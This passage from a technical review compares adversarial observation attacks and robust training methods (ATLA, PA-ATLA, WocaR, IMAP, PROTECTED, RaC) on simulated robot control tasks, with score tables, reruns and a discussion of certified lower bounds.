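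With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO, compared with 2.1 times for ATLA. On Walker2d, Advis had a higher average return than the smoothness regularizer against the strongest 1 or 2 per cent of attackers, but a lower one against the strongest 3 to 10 per cent.

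## Does the robustness carry over to other attackers?

A victim learns to resist one attacker in training and may meet a different one in use. In theory this need not matter. If ν* is the optimal attacker on a victim π, then

J(π, ν*) ≤ J(π, ν)

for every other attacker ν with the same budget. Suppose the optimal attacker leaves Hopper an average return of 2000. Random noise, MAD, RS, PA-AD and any attack that nobody has invented yet must then leave it at least 2000 too, as long as they shift each coordinate by no more than 0.075. Doing well against the optimal attacker therefore puts a floor under the victim's average return.

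ATLA's training attacker is not optimal, and it keeps changing along with the victim. If the victim earns a reward of 2000 against this attacker but would earn 500 against the optimal one, its worst-case reward is 500, which can't be determined from the rewards recorded in training.

The floor also applies only to average return and only within the budget. An attacker that has a larger budget, or that pushes the robot as well as altering its observations, may lower the return below the floor. Some attackers may have a goal other than lowering return. For example, one could make a robot drift sideways while it keeps most of its forward speed and so most of its reward.

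### Each method under the other's attacker

Sun and colleagues tested ATLA and PA-ATLA victims against both SA-RL and PA-AD. ATLA here means the version with an LSTM and the smoothness regularizer. The table includes SA-PPO for comparison. The scores are averages over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Victim | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3705 | 2652 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
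| Hopper | ATLA | 3291 | 2814 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3449 | 3145 | 3002 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4487 | 3668 | 3808 | 2908 | 1042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3842 | 3836 | 3239 | 3663 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4178 | 4024 | 3966 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3632 | 3624 | 3283 | 3028 | 2512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6157 | 5790 | 4806 | 5058 | 2576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6289 | 5961 | 5226 | 4872 | 3840 |
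| Ant | SA-PPO | 4292 | 4662 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5359 | 5240 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5469 | 5328 | 4124 | 3694 | 2986 |

On every robot, ATLA did better than PA-ATLA under SA-RL but worse under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues suggest that a victim may adapt to the type of attacker it trains against. But ATLA's lead under SA-RL is only 71 to 243 points, about two standard errors in each case, whereas PA-ATLA's lead under PA-AD is 1024 to 2766 points, always more than five standard errors.

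ATLA's small advantage under SA-RL was also inconsistent in the shorter training runs described earlier, where PA-ATLA scored higher on Walker2d (2332 against 2170) and Ant (2685 against 2208). In those runs, PA-ATLA again led under PA-AD on all four robots.

ATLA's score on Ant falls from 3765 under SA-RL to 220 under PA-AD, probably mostly because PA-AD is much stronger on a robot with 111 observation coordinates. Overfitting to SA-RL is unlikely to be the main cause, because SA-PPO never trained against SA-RL and fell even further, from 2511 to −1296.

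The HalfCheetah results are better evidence of over-specialisation. There, PA-AD does slightly less damage than SA-RL to an ordinary PPO victim. It lowers SA-PPO's score by only 516 points more than SA-RL does, but lowers the ATLA victim's score by 2482 points more. Training against SA-RL seems to have protected the ATLA victim much better from SA-RL than from PA-AD. However, this victim also has a memory, which may simply have made strong attacks harder to find with SA-RL.

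On Hopper, the PA-ATLA victim, which had trained against PA-AD, scored 1529 under SA-RL and 2521 under PA-AD. PA-AD was the stronger attack on the other Hopper victims in these tests, including the undefended one. The PA-ATLA victim may have learned to counter the attacks that PA-AD finds. Its gradients may also have become misleading, which, as described earlier, would defeat PA-AD but not SA-RL. Giving PA-AD more gradient steps would help distinguish the two explanations. In the shorter runs, the PA-ATLA victim scored 1119 under SA-RL and 1024 under PA-AD, so PA-AD was the stronger attack there.

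On Hopper, an experimenter who tested only with PA-AD, because it was the strongest attack known, would have overstated this victim's worst-attack score by almost 1000 points.

The robustness carried over well to the weaker attacks. Neither method trains against MAD, yet both kinds of victim kept at least 85 per cent of their natural reward under it. ATLA's robustness is partly due to the smoothness regularizer. Under RS, PA-ATLA did much better than ATLA on three robots and equally well on Ant.

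Sun and colleagues judge PA-ATLA the more robust method partly because its average score over five attacks, including random noise, is higher. An attacker with a choice would not use random noise, so the lowest score in each row is a better measure. PA-ATLA also scores higher on that measure for all four robots.

### A walker that hops on one leg

Liang and colleagues, who developed WocaR, also compared how the trained robots move on Walker2d. Their PA-ATLA victim hops forward on one leg, while their WocaR victim lowers its body and walks. They call the hop counter-intuitive and suggest it may be a sign of overfitting to a specific attacker. A victim could indeed come to rely on a movement that its training attacker never learned to disturb.

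The Walker2d scores do not suggest that PA-ATLA over-specialised to PA-AD, the attack it trained against. The PA-ATLA victim scored lowest under PA-AD. Under SA-RL, which it had not trained against, it scored 3450, compared with 2908 for SA-PPO and 3770 for WocaR. PA-ATLA does, however, look over-specialised on Hopper.

A single gait is weak evidence. Walker2d's reward does not require the robot to use both legs, so PPO might learn to hop even without an attacker. Liang and colleagues chose the agents they reported from 30 by median performance, but an agent with median performance need not have a typical gait. Counting how many victims hop under each training method, including ordinary PPO, would be more informative. The experimenter could then check whether the hopping victims do worse than the walking ones against unfamiliar attackers.

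### IMAP: an attacker that explores

SA-RL needs the victim's rewards and PA-AD needs its weights. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposed an attacker that needs neither, called IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy). IMAP observes the true state and can alter the victim's observation within the budget, but it has no access to the victim's network, training settings or training reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that an outsider would not have the reward, because a deployed robot needs only its policy network.

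Instead of the reward, IMAP uses a simple signal of success, such as whether the robot has run far enough. This signal gives an attacker little guidance. Suppose a walking robot falls only if the attacker makes it lean forward for 30 steps in a row. SA-RL explores by adding random noise to its choices, so it is unlikely to push in the same direction 30 times, and a push that does not end in a fall may earn it nothing. IMAP also earns a bonus for exploring. A slight lean is unusual at first, so the attacker learns to cause one. Once slight leans are familiar, only deeper ones earn a large bonus, and eventually the robot falls.

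The attacker maximises

J_attack + τ J_bonus,

where J_attack is the negative of the victim's success and τ is the weight on exploration. There are four versions of the bonus:

- **State coverage** is the entropy of the states that the victim visits under the current attacker, which is highest when the visits are spread evenly.
- **Policy coverage** is the same measure over the whole training history, so the attacker gains most from states that none of its earlier versions reached.
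- **Risk** is higher the closer the victim stays to a chosen bad state, by default its starting position.
- **Divergence** measures how differently the attacker behaves from its own earlier versions.

The program estimates how unusual a state is by measuring the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among stored states. A large distance means that the attacker has rarely been near that state.

The bonus can distract the attacker from doing harm, so Zheng and colleagues added an optional rule that lowers τ, the weight on exploration, when the attack gets weaker. They set τ = 1/(1 + λ), with λ starting at zero. After each update, λ rises by η times any drop in J_attack and falls by η times any gain. With η = 5, a drop of 0.2 raises λ from 0 to 1 and halves τ.

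Exploration helps an attacker most when the victim succeeds only by reaching a finish line. On a version of Walker2d that works this way, SA-RL lowered the victim's average score from 0.95 to 0.85, while IMAP with the risk bonus lowered it to −0.04.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked robust victims on the usual four robots, without the optional rule. They ran SA-RL with the same success signal as IMAP, to make the comparison fair. The table gives average rewards over 300 episodes, with the lowest of the four versions in the IMAP column:

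| Robot | Victim | No attack | SA-RL | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA, memoryless | 2559 | 875 | 639 |
| Hopper | ATLA, LSTM and regularizer | 3291 | 1585 | 1536 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 3616 | 1850 | 1646 |
| Walker2d | ATLA, memoryless | 3138 | 1163 | 991 |
| Walker2d | ATLA, LSTM and regularizer | 3842 | 3508 | 2868 |
| Walker2d | WocaR | 4156 | 2871 | 2740 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA, memoryless | 5417 | 1696 | 1711 |
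| HalfCheetah | ATLA, LSTM and regularizer | 6157 | 4170 | 4202 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 6032 | 4257 | 3734 |
| Ant | ATLA, memoryless | 4894 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | ATLA, LSTM and regularizer | 5359 | 3125 | 2611 |

The scores of 0 on Ant have a standard deviation of 0. A robot is unlikely to score exactly 0 in all 300 episodes, so the table may list negative rewards as 0.

Memoryless ATLA was less robust than it appeared in the 2021 tests. Its score on Walker2d under the worst attack was 2213 in those tests, but IMAP reduced it to 991. IMAP's exploration explains little of the difference, because SA-RL with the success signal reduced the score to 1163. That attacker had less information than the original SA-RL but did much more damage, so these scores depend heavily on how well a particular attacker learns.

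IMAP removed between a quarter and just over half of the natural reward from ATLA victims with an LSTM and the regularizer. PA-AD had already done more damage to this kind of victim on all four robots, so IMAP does not lower the victim's worst-attack scores. IMAP does show that an attacker can do considerable harm without the victim's weights or rewards, though it still needs the true states and a great many episodes with the victim.

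Under attack by IMAP, WocaR victims lost 54 per cent of their natural reward on Hopper, 34 per cent on Walker2d and 38 per cent on HalfCheetah. The paper's abstract gives a range of 34 to 54 per cent for four tasks, but the table of scores covers WocaR on only three. SA-RL with the same success signal reduced reward by 49, 31 and 29 per cent, so the exploration bonus added between 3 and 9 percentage points. This comparison favours IMAP because its figures are the best of four versions.

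Zheng and colleagues illustrate the attack with frames of the WocaR walker. SA-RL fails to make the walker fall or slow down, while IMAP makes it lean forward and fall, even though its lowered body had seemed sensible compared with the PA-ATLA victim's hop. The average scores on Walker2d, 2871 under SA-RL and 2740 under IMAP, are too close to show that either attack is stronger.

No bonus worked best on every task. Against ATLA with an LSTM and the regularizer, the risk bonus did the most damage on Ant, where none of the other three versions beat SA-RL. On Walker2d, policy coverage did the most damage, and the risk bonus did less than SA-RL. A victim that withstands one version may therefore still fail under another. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage, which did best on average, and then trying the rest. They did not test PA-ATLA.

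### Errors that change slowly, and other budgets

An ordinary attacker can reverse its error completely from one step to the next. Real errors are often more persistent, as when a badly mounted sensor reads too high all day. Liang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced GRAD, therefore tested attacks that also limit how fast the error can change. If δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

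‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄,

with ε̄ usually set to ε/5. On Hopper this allows the error in each coordinate to change by 0.015 per step, so the attacker needs ten steps to go from overstating a lean by 0.075 to understating it by the same amount.

This extra limit cannot help an optimal attacker, since every attack that satisfies it is also an ordinary attack. But it did help trained attackers. Attacks on a WocaR victim worked well at ε̄ = 0.02, and the victim's reward rose as Liang and colleagues loosened the limit. The stronger attacks were still allowed under the looser limits, so the attackers trained there must have missed them, probably because a narrower range of choices is easier to search. This is direct evidence that a victim's score under an ordinary trained attacker can be well above its worst-case score.

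Slowly changing errors may also make a victim's memory less useful, as in the earlier example of a robot moving along a line.

Liang and colleagues tested both ordinary PA-ATLA and the version trained against PA-AD with slowly changing errors. They report that under such errors GRAD averaged 45 per cent more reward than the strongest earlier method. Training PA-ATLA on this kind of attack was therefore not enough to match GRAD, although GRAD also trained for longer.

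A smaller budget permits only some of the same attacks, so the victim's worst-case return cannot be lower than at the training budget. A larger budget has no such guarantee. For example, a Hopper policy that stays upright with errors of 0.075 might fall at 0.08. The main tests of ATLA and PA-ATLA on the robots use only the training budget, so they do not show how quickly robustness declines beyond it. In the HalfCheetah tests of reward-preserving attacks, victims trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength.

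### PROTECTED: choosing among several policies

A policy trained for the worst attack may earn less when the attack is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with PROTECTED, a framework that trains several policies and, during use, adjusts the probability of choosing each one according to the rewards the victim earns. GRAD also keeps several victim policies, but it fixes their probabilities at the end of training.

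The set should contain only policies that add something. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose there are four policies and the attacker is either absent or present:

| Policy | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 5 |

Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average return of 8 without an attack and 4 under attack. This beats C in both cases, so C is dominated and the victim can discard it. D is worth keeping because a mixture of A and B must use A three quarters of the time to average 9 without an attack, and it then averages only 3 under attack.

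PROTECTED builds its set one policy at a time. With policies π₁ to πₖ already in the set, it trains a new policy π and an attacker ν together to maximise

J(π, ν) − max over i of J(πᵢ, ν).

PPO trains the new policy to increase its return under the current attacker. SA-RL or PA-AD trains the attacker to widen the new policy's lead in return over the best existing policy, whereas ATLA trains its attacker to minimise the policy's return. This favours attacks that no existing policy in the set handles well, and the new policy learns to handle them.

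During use, the victim draws one policy at the start of each episode and uses it throughout. It then updates its probabilities of drawing each policy with an algorithm for adversarial bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of that option. The algorithm credits the chosen policy with its reward divided by the probability of having chosen it, so a policy with probability 0.2 that earns 3 gets a credit of 15. Policies with more total credit become more probable. The division makes up for the episodes in which the victim did not try a policy, so each policy's average credit per episode equals its average reward.

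The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much less the victim earns than the best single policy would have earned against the same sequence of attackers. If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the set has K policies and the victim plays T episodes, the expected regret per episode is at most

2H √(K ln K / T) + δ.

The last term, δ, is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it against any attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that the construction reaches any chosen δ above zero after finitely many rounds, provided it solves the optimisation problem exactly each time, which PPO does not guarantee.

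With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 0.2H, or a fifth of the highest possible return. Reducing it to a fiftieth of that return would take 80,000 episodes. The victim learned faster than this in the experiments, identifying its best policy within 800 episodes against each attacker that did not change. On a robot, 800 episodes can still mean 800,000 steps, some of them taken with a poorly chosen policy.

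Liu and colleagues also prove that the set sometimes has to be very large. In their example, which has only two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4, where H is the number of steps. With ten steps, that is 1,024 policies. Such cases may not arise on robots, where small errors in the observation usually correspond to small differences in the true state.

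On the four robots, a set of five policies gave these results. The worst-attack scores cover random noise, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD:

| Robot | PROTECTED, no attack | PROTECTED, worst attack | PA-ATLA, worst attack | WocaR, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3652 | 2526 | 1529 | 2390 |
| Walker2d | 6319 | 5803 | 2248 | 2722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7095 | 4411 | 3840 | 4269 |
| Ant | 5769 | 4312 | 2986 | 3164 |

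PROTECTED had the highest worst-attack score on every robot, although its leads over WocaR on Hopper and HalfCheetah are less than one and a half standard errors. It also had the highest natural reward of the methods compared, so it avoided the drop in natural reward that usually comes with robustness. In separate tests, three or fewer policies were enough to beat the other methods under PA-AD.

On Walker2d, better training may explain part of PROTECTED's lead. The PROTECTED victim earned 5803 under PA-AD, more than the 4472 that the ordinary PPO victim from 2021 earned with no attack. PROTECTED takes about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of the extra training from that of having several policies.

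The comparison also favors PROTECTED because, unlike the other victims, it can use the rewards from earlier episodes to find out which policy works best against the attacker, which is easy when the attacker is fixed. Liu and colleagues did test changing attacks on Ant by switching PA-AD on and off, either periodically or at random, and PROTECTED's average reward stayed above the other methods'. A harder test would be an attacker that waits until the victim has settled on one policy and then changes to the attack that hurts that policy most.

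### Attacks computed on a frozen network

ATLA keeps training its attacker so that the victim cannot adapt to a fixed opponent. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed attacker instead. Four simulated robots share one policy and must reach their goals on a small grid without blocking one another. Each robot observes only the 25 cells around it. The program first trains an ordinary PPO policy and freezes a copy. During robust training, it uses the frozen copy's gradients to compute false observations, which replace about 30 per cent of the observations in each batch.

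In early experiments, the program computed its attacks from the gradients of the policy it was training. Within a few updates, the policy's entropy fell below 0.2 nats, compared with 1.6 for an even choice among the five actions. At 0.2 nats, a policy chooses the same action about 96 per cent of the time, if the other four are equally likely. PPO cannot learn much when the policy so rarely tries other actions. According to the paper, the policy keeps changing to avoid an attack that keeps adapting to it, until only a deterministic policy is stable. The paper gives no scores for these experiments, and they used a gradient attack rather than a learned attacker, so they do not show that ATLA would fail on the same task.

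The recipe also includes the smoothness regularizer, which searches for the worst false observation using the current policy. Part of the training therefore follows the policy as it changes, so the results cannot show that the frozen copy is enough by itself.

The policies were tested in 21 attack settings. Some attacks used the finished policy's own gradients to compute false observations, and others added kinds of noise that the training attacks had not included. Without an attack, the ordinary policy succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time and the robust policy 96.7 per cent. In the worst setting, the ordinary policy succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time and the robust policy 59.2 per cent. A further round of training, which makes the policy hold its preferred action more firmly under random noise, raised the worst result to 77.5 per cent, with 95.0 per cent success without an attack.

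The robustness extended some way beyond the training budget of 0.15. Under a gradient attack with ten steps and five random starting points, the success rates were:

| Policy | Budget 0.20 | Budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Robust policy | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Robust policy with further training | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The ten-step attack was far from the strongest available. It left the ordinary policy's success at 72.5 per cent, while a single large gradient step at a budget of 0.20 cut it to 2.5 per cent. The robust policies may therefore have weaknesses that the ten-step attack did not expose too. None of the 21 settings used a learned attacker, which could plan several moves ahead to make one robot block another.

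## Do the published scores hold up when rerun?

A worst-attack score depends on which victim is reported and which attackers are trained against it. Both vary a lot from run to run, which is why Zhang and colleagues picked the median of 21 victims, trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers against it and reported its lowest average reward across those attackers. Because the paper reports the median victim rather than the best, a rerun should produce a better victim about as often as a worse one.

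However, the median victim is chosen by ranking victims under the weaker attacks only, and it may rank far from the middle under SA-RL. The two kinds of attack can give very different results. For example, only SA-RL could make the HalfCheetah victim with an LSTM run backwards. If the two rankings were unrelated, the reported SA-RL score would be no more typical than that of a victim picked at random.

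The attackers also differ between methods. For an ATLA victim, Zhang and colleagues tried attacker learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those of the attacker it trained against. For other victims, they used the same multiples of the victim's own learning rates. On Walker2d, attacker learning rates ranged from 0.0009 to 0.009 for the ATLA victim with an LSTM and the regularizer, but from 0.00012 to 0.0012 for SA-PPO, so the two victims faced largely different sets of attackers.

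SA-PPO also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues tuned it on the same kind of test that they used to judge it. They trained 21 victims at each candidate penalty weight and picked the weight whose median victim scored highest under its worst attack.

### What the plus-or-minus figure measures

On Hopper, the 2021 tables give SA-PPO a reward of 3705 ± 2 without an attack and 1076 ± 791 under SA-RL. The ± values are standard deviations over 50 episodes of one victim, so the ± 2 means that this particular robot hops almost identically every time. Another SA-PPO victim's score could differ from 3705 by more than 2 points.

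A standard error calculated from this figure has the same limit. Only repeated training can show how much the score would change with a new victim.

### The 2025 rerun

Nakanishi and colleagues retrained the on-policy methods with the original code. They kept the published settings for ATLA and WocaR, but retuned the entropy bonus and the attacker's settings for PA-ATLA. They trained eight victims per method and tested the median one over 20 episodes. If scores are normally distributed across training runs, the median of eight has a standard deviation about 43 per cent as large as that of a single run, compared with 27 per cent for the median of 21.

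ATLA allows a direct comparison under two attacks, RS and SA-RL trained by PPO. The victims all have an LSTM and, except on Walker2d, the smoothness regularizer:

| Robot | RS: 2021 | RS: 2025 | SA-RL: 2021 | SA-RL: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2244 | 2158 | 1772 | 1806 |
| Walker2d | 3219 | 3425 | 3463 | 3416 |
| HalfCheetah | 4806 | 4520 | 5058 | 3504 |
| Ant | 4136 | 3825 | 3765 | 2726 |

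The RS scores held up well on all four robots, and so did the SA-RL scores on Hopper and Walker2d. The SA-RL scores fell by 1554 points on HalfCheetah and 1039 on Ant. The published and rerun Ant scores have standard deviations of 101 and 58 between episodes, so the drop is more than 50 times its standard error. A small standard deviation between episodes therefore doesn't indicate that a rerun will give a similar score.

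The ranking of the methods changed much more. The next table compares the rerun's worst-attack scores with the original ones, which come from Sun and colleagues for ATLA and PA-ATLA and from Liang and colleagues for WocaR. The rerun's ATLA victim on Walker2d lacked the regularizer that the original had.

| Robot | ATLA: original | ATLA: rerun | PA-ATLA: original | PA-ATLA: rerun | WocaR: original | WocaR: rerun |
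|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1232 | 1806 | 1529 | 1020 | 2390 | 1575 |
| Walker2d | 1224 | 2359 | 2248 | 1625 | 2722 | 3791 |
| HalfCheetah | 2576 | 3504 | 3840 | 3235 | 4269 | 1566 |
| Ant | 220 | 2408 | 2986 | 2700 | 3164 | −637 |

PA-ATLA originally scored higher than ATLA on every robot. In the rerun it did so only on Ant, where its lead shrank from 2766 points to 292. ATLA now leads by about five standard errors on Hopper, but by less than one and a half on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so only the Hopper result is a clear reversal.

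Most of PA-ATLA's original advantage came from scores under PA-AD, which had reduced the ATLA victim on Ant to 220. In the rerun, ATLA scored 2408 on Ant under PA-AD trained by PPO. It also scored higher than originally reported on Hopper (2050, up from 1232) and HalfCheetah (3795, up from 2576). Either the new ATLA victims resist PA-AD better, or the new PA-AD attackers did not learn as well.

WocaR had the highest published score of the three methods on every robot, but in the rerun it led only on Walker2d. On Ant it scored more than 3000 points below the other two.

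### Attackers that learn by SAC

The tests of 2021 and 2022 trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers on these robots by PPO. Nakanishi and colleagues also trained both kinds by SAC. They used about 70 training runs to find the strongest PPO attackers for each victim, but only four SAC runs for each kind of attack. On Walker2d the victims' average rewards were:

| Victim | SA-RL by PPO | SA-RL by SAC | PA-AD by PPO | PA-AD by SAC |
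|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1961 | 540 | 2098 | 624 |
| PPO with regularizer | 4101 | 293 | 3967 | 281 |
| ATLA | 3416 | 2359 | 3284 | 2406 |
| PA-ATLA | 1765 | 2574 | 1834 | 1625 |
| WocaR | 4441 | 4238 | 4376 | 4127 |

Regularized PPO had the lowest worst-attack score of the five victims, but it would have had the highest without the SAC attackers. Its score of 293 has a standard deviation of 900 over 20 episodes, which would fit a robot that fell almost immediately in 19 episodes and walked normally in the other.

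Whether SAC or PPO trains the more damaging attacker depends on the robot. Across the same five victims and two kinds of attack, SAC attackers did more damage than PPO attackers in nine of ten comparisons on Walker2d and seven on HalfCheetah, but in only two on Ant and one on Hopper. An experimenter who trains attackers with only one of these algorithms can therefore miss a serious weakness.

### A control for the attacker's contribution

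The regularized PPO victims in the rerun had an LSTM, and Nakanishi and colleagues suggest this is why these victims look more robust than in earlier papers. They had the memory and the regularizer but trained without an attacker, a control that the 2021 tests lacked. They trained for as many victim steps as the ATLA victims.

| Robot | LSTM and regularizer | ATLA | ATLA's lead | Lead in standard errors |
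|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1528 | 1806 | 278 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d | 281 | 2359 | 2078 | 4.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2839 | 3504 | 665 | 1.8 |
| Ant | 3196 | 2408 | −788 | −27 |

ATLA's largest lead, on Walker2d, is the hardest of its three to interpret. The ATLA victim there lacked the regularizer, so it differs from the regularized PPO victim in more than the training attacker. The lead also depends on the SAC attackers, without which regularized PPO would lead by 3967 to 3284.

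The comparison is cleaner on the other three robots. ATLA's leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small enough that noise between episodes might explain them, but its deficit on Ant is far too large for that. However, ATLA's SA-RL score on Ant changed by more than 1000 points between 2021 and 2025, so new training runs could reverse any of these three results.

### Why the scores might have moved

Stronger attackers lower scores, but a uniform change in attack strength cannot explain why ATLA's worst-attack score rose on all four robots while PA-ATLA's fell on all four. The strength could still have changed differently for each victim, since an attacker's best settings depend on the victim. The SAC attackers are not the main reason for the falls. Without them, PA-ATLA would still score below its original figures on every robot, and WocaR would score 2630 on HalfCheetah and 896 on Ant.

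Some victim policies scored differently in the rerun even without an attack. PA-ATLA's natural reward on Hopper was 2522, compared with 3449 originally, and WocaR's on HalfCheetah was 4388 instead of 6032. Ordinary variation between training runs could produce such gaps, especially when the median is taken over only eight runs.

Nakanishi and colleagues retuned PA-ATLA, but their search may have found worse settings than the original search did. WocaR's published code lacks the state weights, so a rerun with it may not reproduce the method behind the original scores.

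A change in the simulator's contact physics or observations can alter how easily a robot falls. Nakanishi and colleagues name version 2 of the Hopper and Ant tasks, while a 2026 rerun of WocaR cites Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. Neither paper tests the same victim in two simulator versions.

These explanations may all be true, and the scores do not show how much each contributed. Attacking the original trained victims with the new attackers would narrow down the causes, because any change in the score would have to come from the attackers or the simulator.

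### A second rerun of WocaR

The 2026 rerun appears in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou), which studies how to set the weight of a robustness penalty. The paper derives upper bounds on the return a victim can lose under the worst attack. For both RADIAL and WocaR, the bound consists of the method's own training term plus the smoothness penalty, which gives a reason to combine that term with the penalty. The paper also corrects the constant in the original smoothness theorem, although at γ = 0.99 this only changes it from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest one-step reward.

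Experimenters usually fix the penalty weight λ before training. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss, for example 20 per cent of the victim's current return, and adjust λ automatically during training. For a victim with a return of 5000, the limit is 1000. If the upper bound on the loss is 1500, λ rises and training puts more weight on robustness. If the bound is 600, λ falls. They call the approach RaC, short for robustness as a constraint. The implementation drops some terms of the bound and estimates its constants from recent data, so it does not guarantee that the victim's true loss stays within the limit.

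They tested each reported victim against 2,328 learned attackers, all trained without SAC. These are the worst-attack scores for memoryless victims trained for 2 million steps:

| Robot | Smoothness only | RADIAL and smoothness | WocaR and smoothness | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1129 | 1054 | 1151 | 1074 | 1487 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3977 | 4444 | 3866 | 4644 |
| HalfCheetah | 3796 | 4614 | 4397 | 4802 | 3728 |

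RaC-SA limits the loss through the smoothness bound, and RaC-Radial through the RADIAL bound. On each robot, one of the two had the highest score, but the limit needs tuning. Under the RS attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 with a limit of 10 per cent, 4680 with 20 per cent and 3769 with 50 per cent.

The combination of WocaR and smoothness is the closest to the original WocaR, which also included a smoothness loss. It scored 4397 on HalfCheetah, close to the original 4269 and far above the 1566 that Nakanishi and colleagues measured. WocaR's failure on HalfCheetah in 2025 may therefore be due to that particular set of runs rather than to the method. Andam and colleagues did not test Ant, where the failure was worst. Both reruns scored below the original on Hopper and above it on Walker2d.

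An SA-RL attacker trained by PPO reduced the smoothness-only victim's score on Walker2d to 401, so PPO attackers can sometimes find a weakness of this size. This victim was different from the one in the 2025 rerun, but it also faced 600 SA-RL attackers, so a larger search may sometimes reveal the same kind of weakness as a change of algorithm.

Andam and colleagues make two choices that raise their scores above the usual ones. They report the victim that scored best under attack in each method's search, not the median victim, and they use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of episodes. A robot that earns 4800 in 80 per cent of episodes and falls at once in the rest has an ordinary average of 3840 but an interquartile mean of 4800. RaC-SA's score of 4858 under RS on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1823, so it may well leave out some falls.

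The paper does not retest ATLA or PA-ATLA, but its smoothness-only scores match those in the same researchers' paper on adversarial importance sampling. RaC-Radial scored higher than the ATLA victims in that paper on all three robots, but those victims were the versions without memory that were trained only briefly.

### What a certificate would add

A certificate is a return that no allowed attacker can push the victim below, so it is a lower bound on the victim's true worst case, while a worst-attack score is an upper bound. If a victim has a certificate of 800 and a worst-attack score of 2400, its true worst case lies between them. A better attacker can narrow this range by lowering the score, and so can a tighter proof by raising the certificate.

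One way to get a certificate is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the victim's observation at each step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) builds on earlier work that does this. A small attack then only shifts the centre of a wide distribution of possible observations. The victim might have seen most of the same observations without the attack, so its behaviour cannot change much on average.

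For a task that the victim either completes or fails, the guarantee has a simple form. If the noisy victim succeeds with probability p without an attack, its success rate under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε limits the total size of the attack over the whole episode. The proof, by Kumar and colleagues in 2021, shows that an attacker who adapts to events can do no better than one who spends the entire budget on one coordinate in the first step. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed success rate is 78 per cent when ε is half of σ and 61 per cent when they are equal. In practice the experimenter estimates p from a sample of episodes, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

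Li and colleagues extend certificates to victims for which a bad episode matters more than a good one. They replace the average return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the return and β is negative. A victim that always earns 10 still scores 10. One that earns 20 or 0 with equal probability has the same average, but at β = −0.1 it scores only 5.7. In their experiments, training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bound, especially for larger budgets. Too much aversion lowered it again because the policies became overly cautious.

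Such a certificate applies to the victim with the added noise, not to the original policy. Its budget covers the whole episode, whereas an ATLA attacker has a separate budget for every coordinate at every step. On Hopper, with 11 coordinates, 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.075, the total size of the attack can reach √11,000 × 0.075, or about 7.9. To guarantee even the 61 per cent in the example, σ would have to be 7.9, almost eight times the normal spread of each sensor reading. A robot could hardly balance with that much noise, so this method cannot give a useful certificate against the attacks in the ATLA tests.
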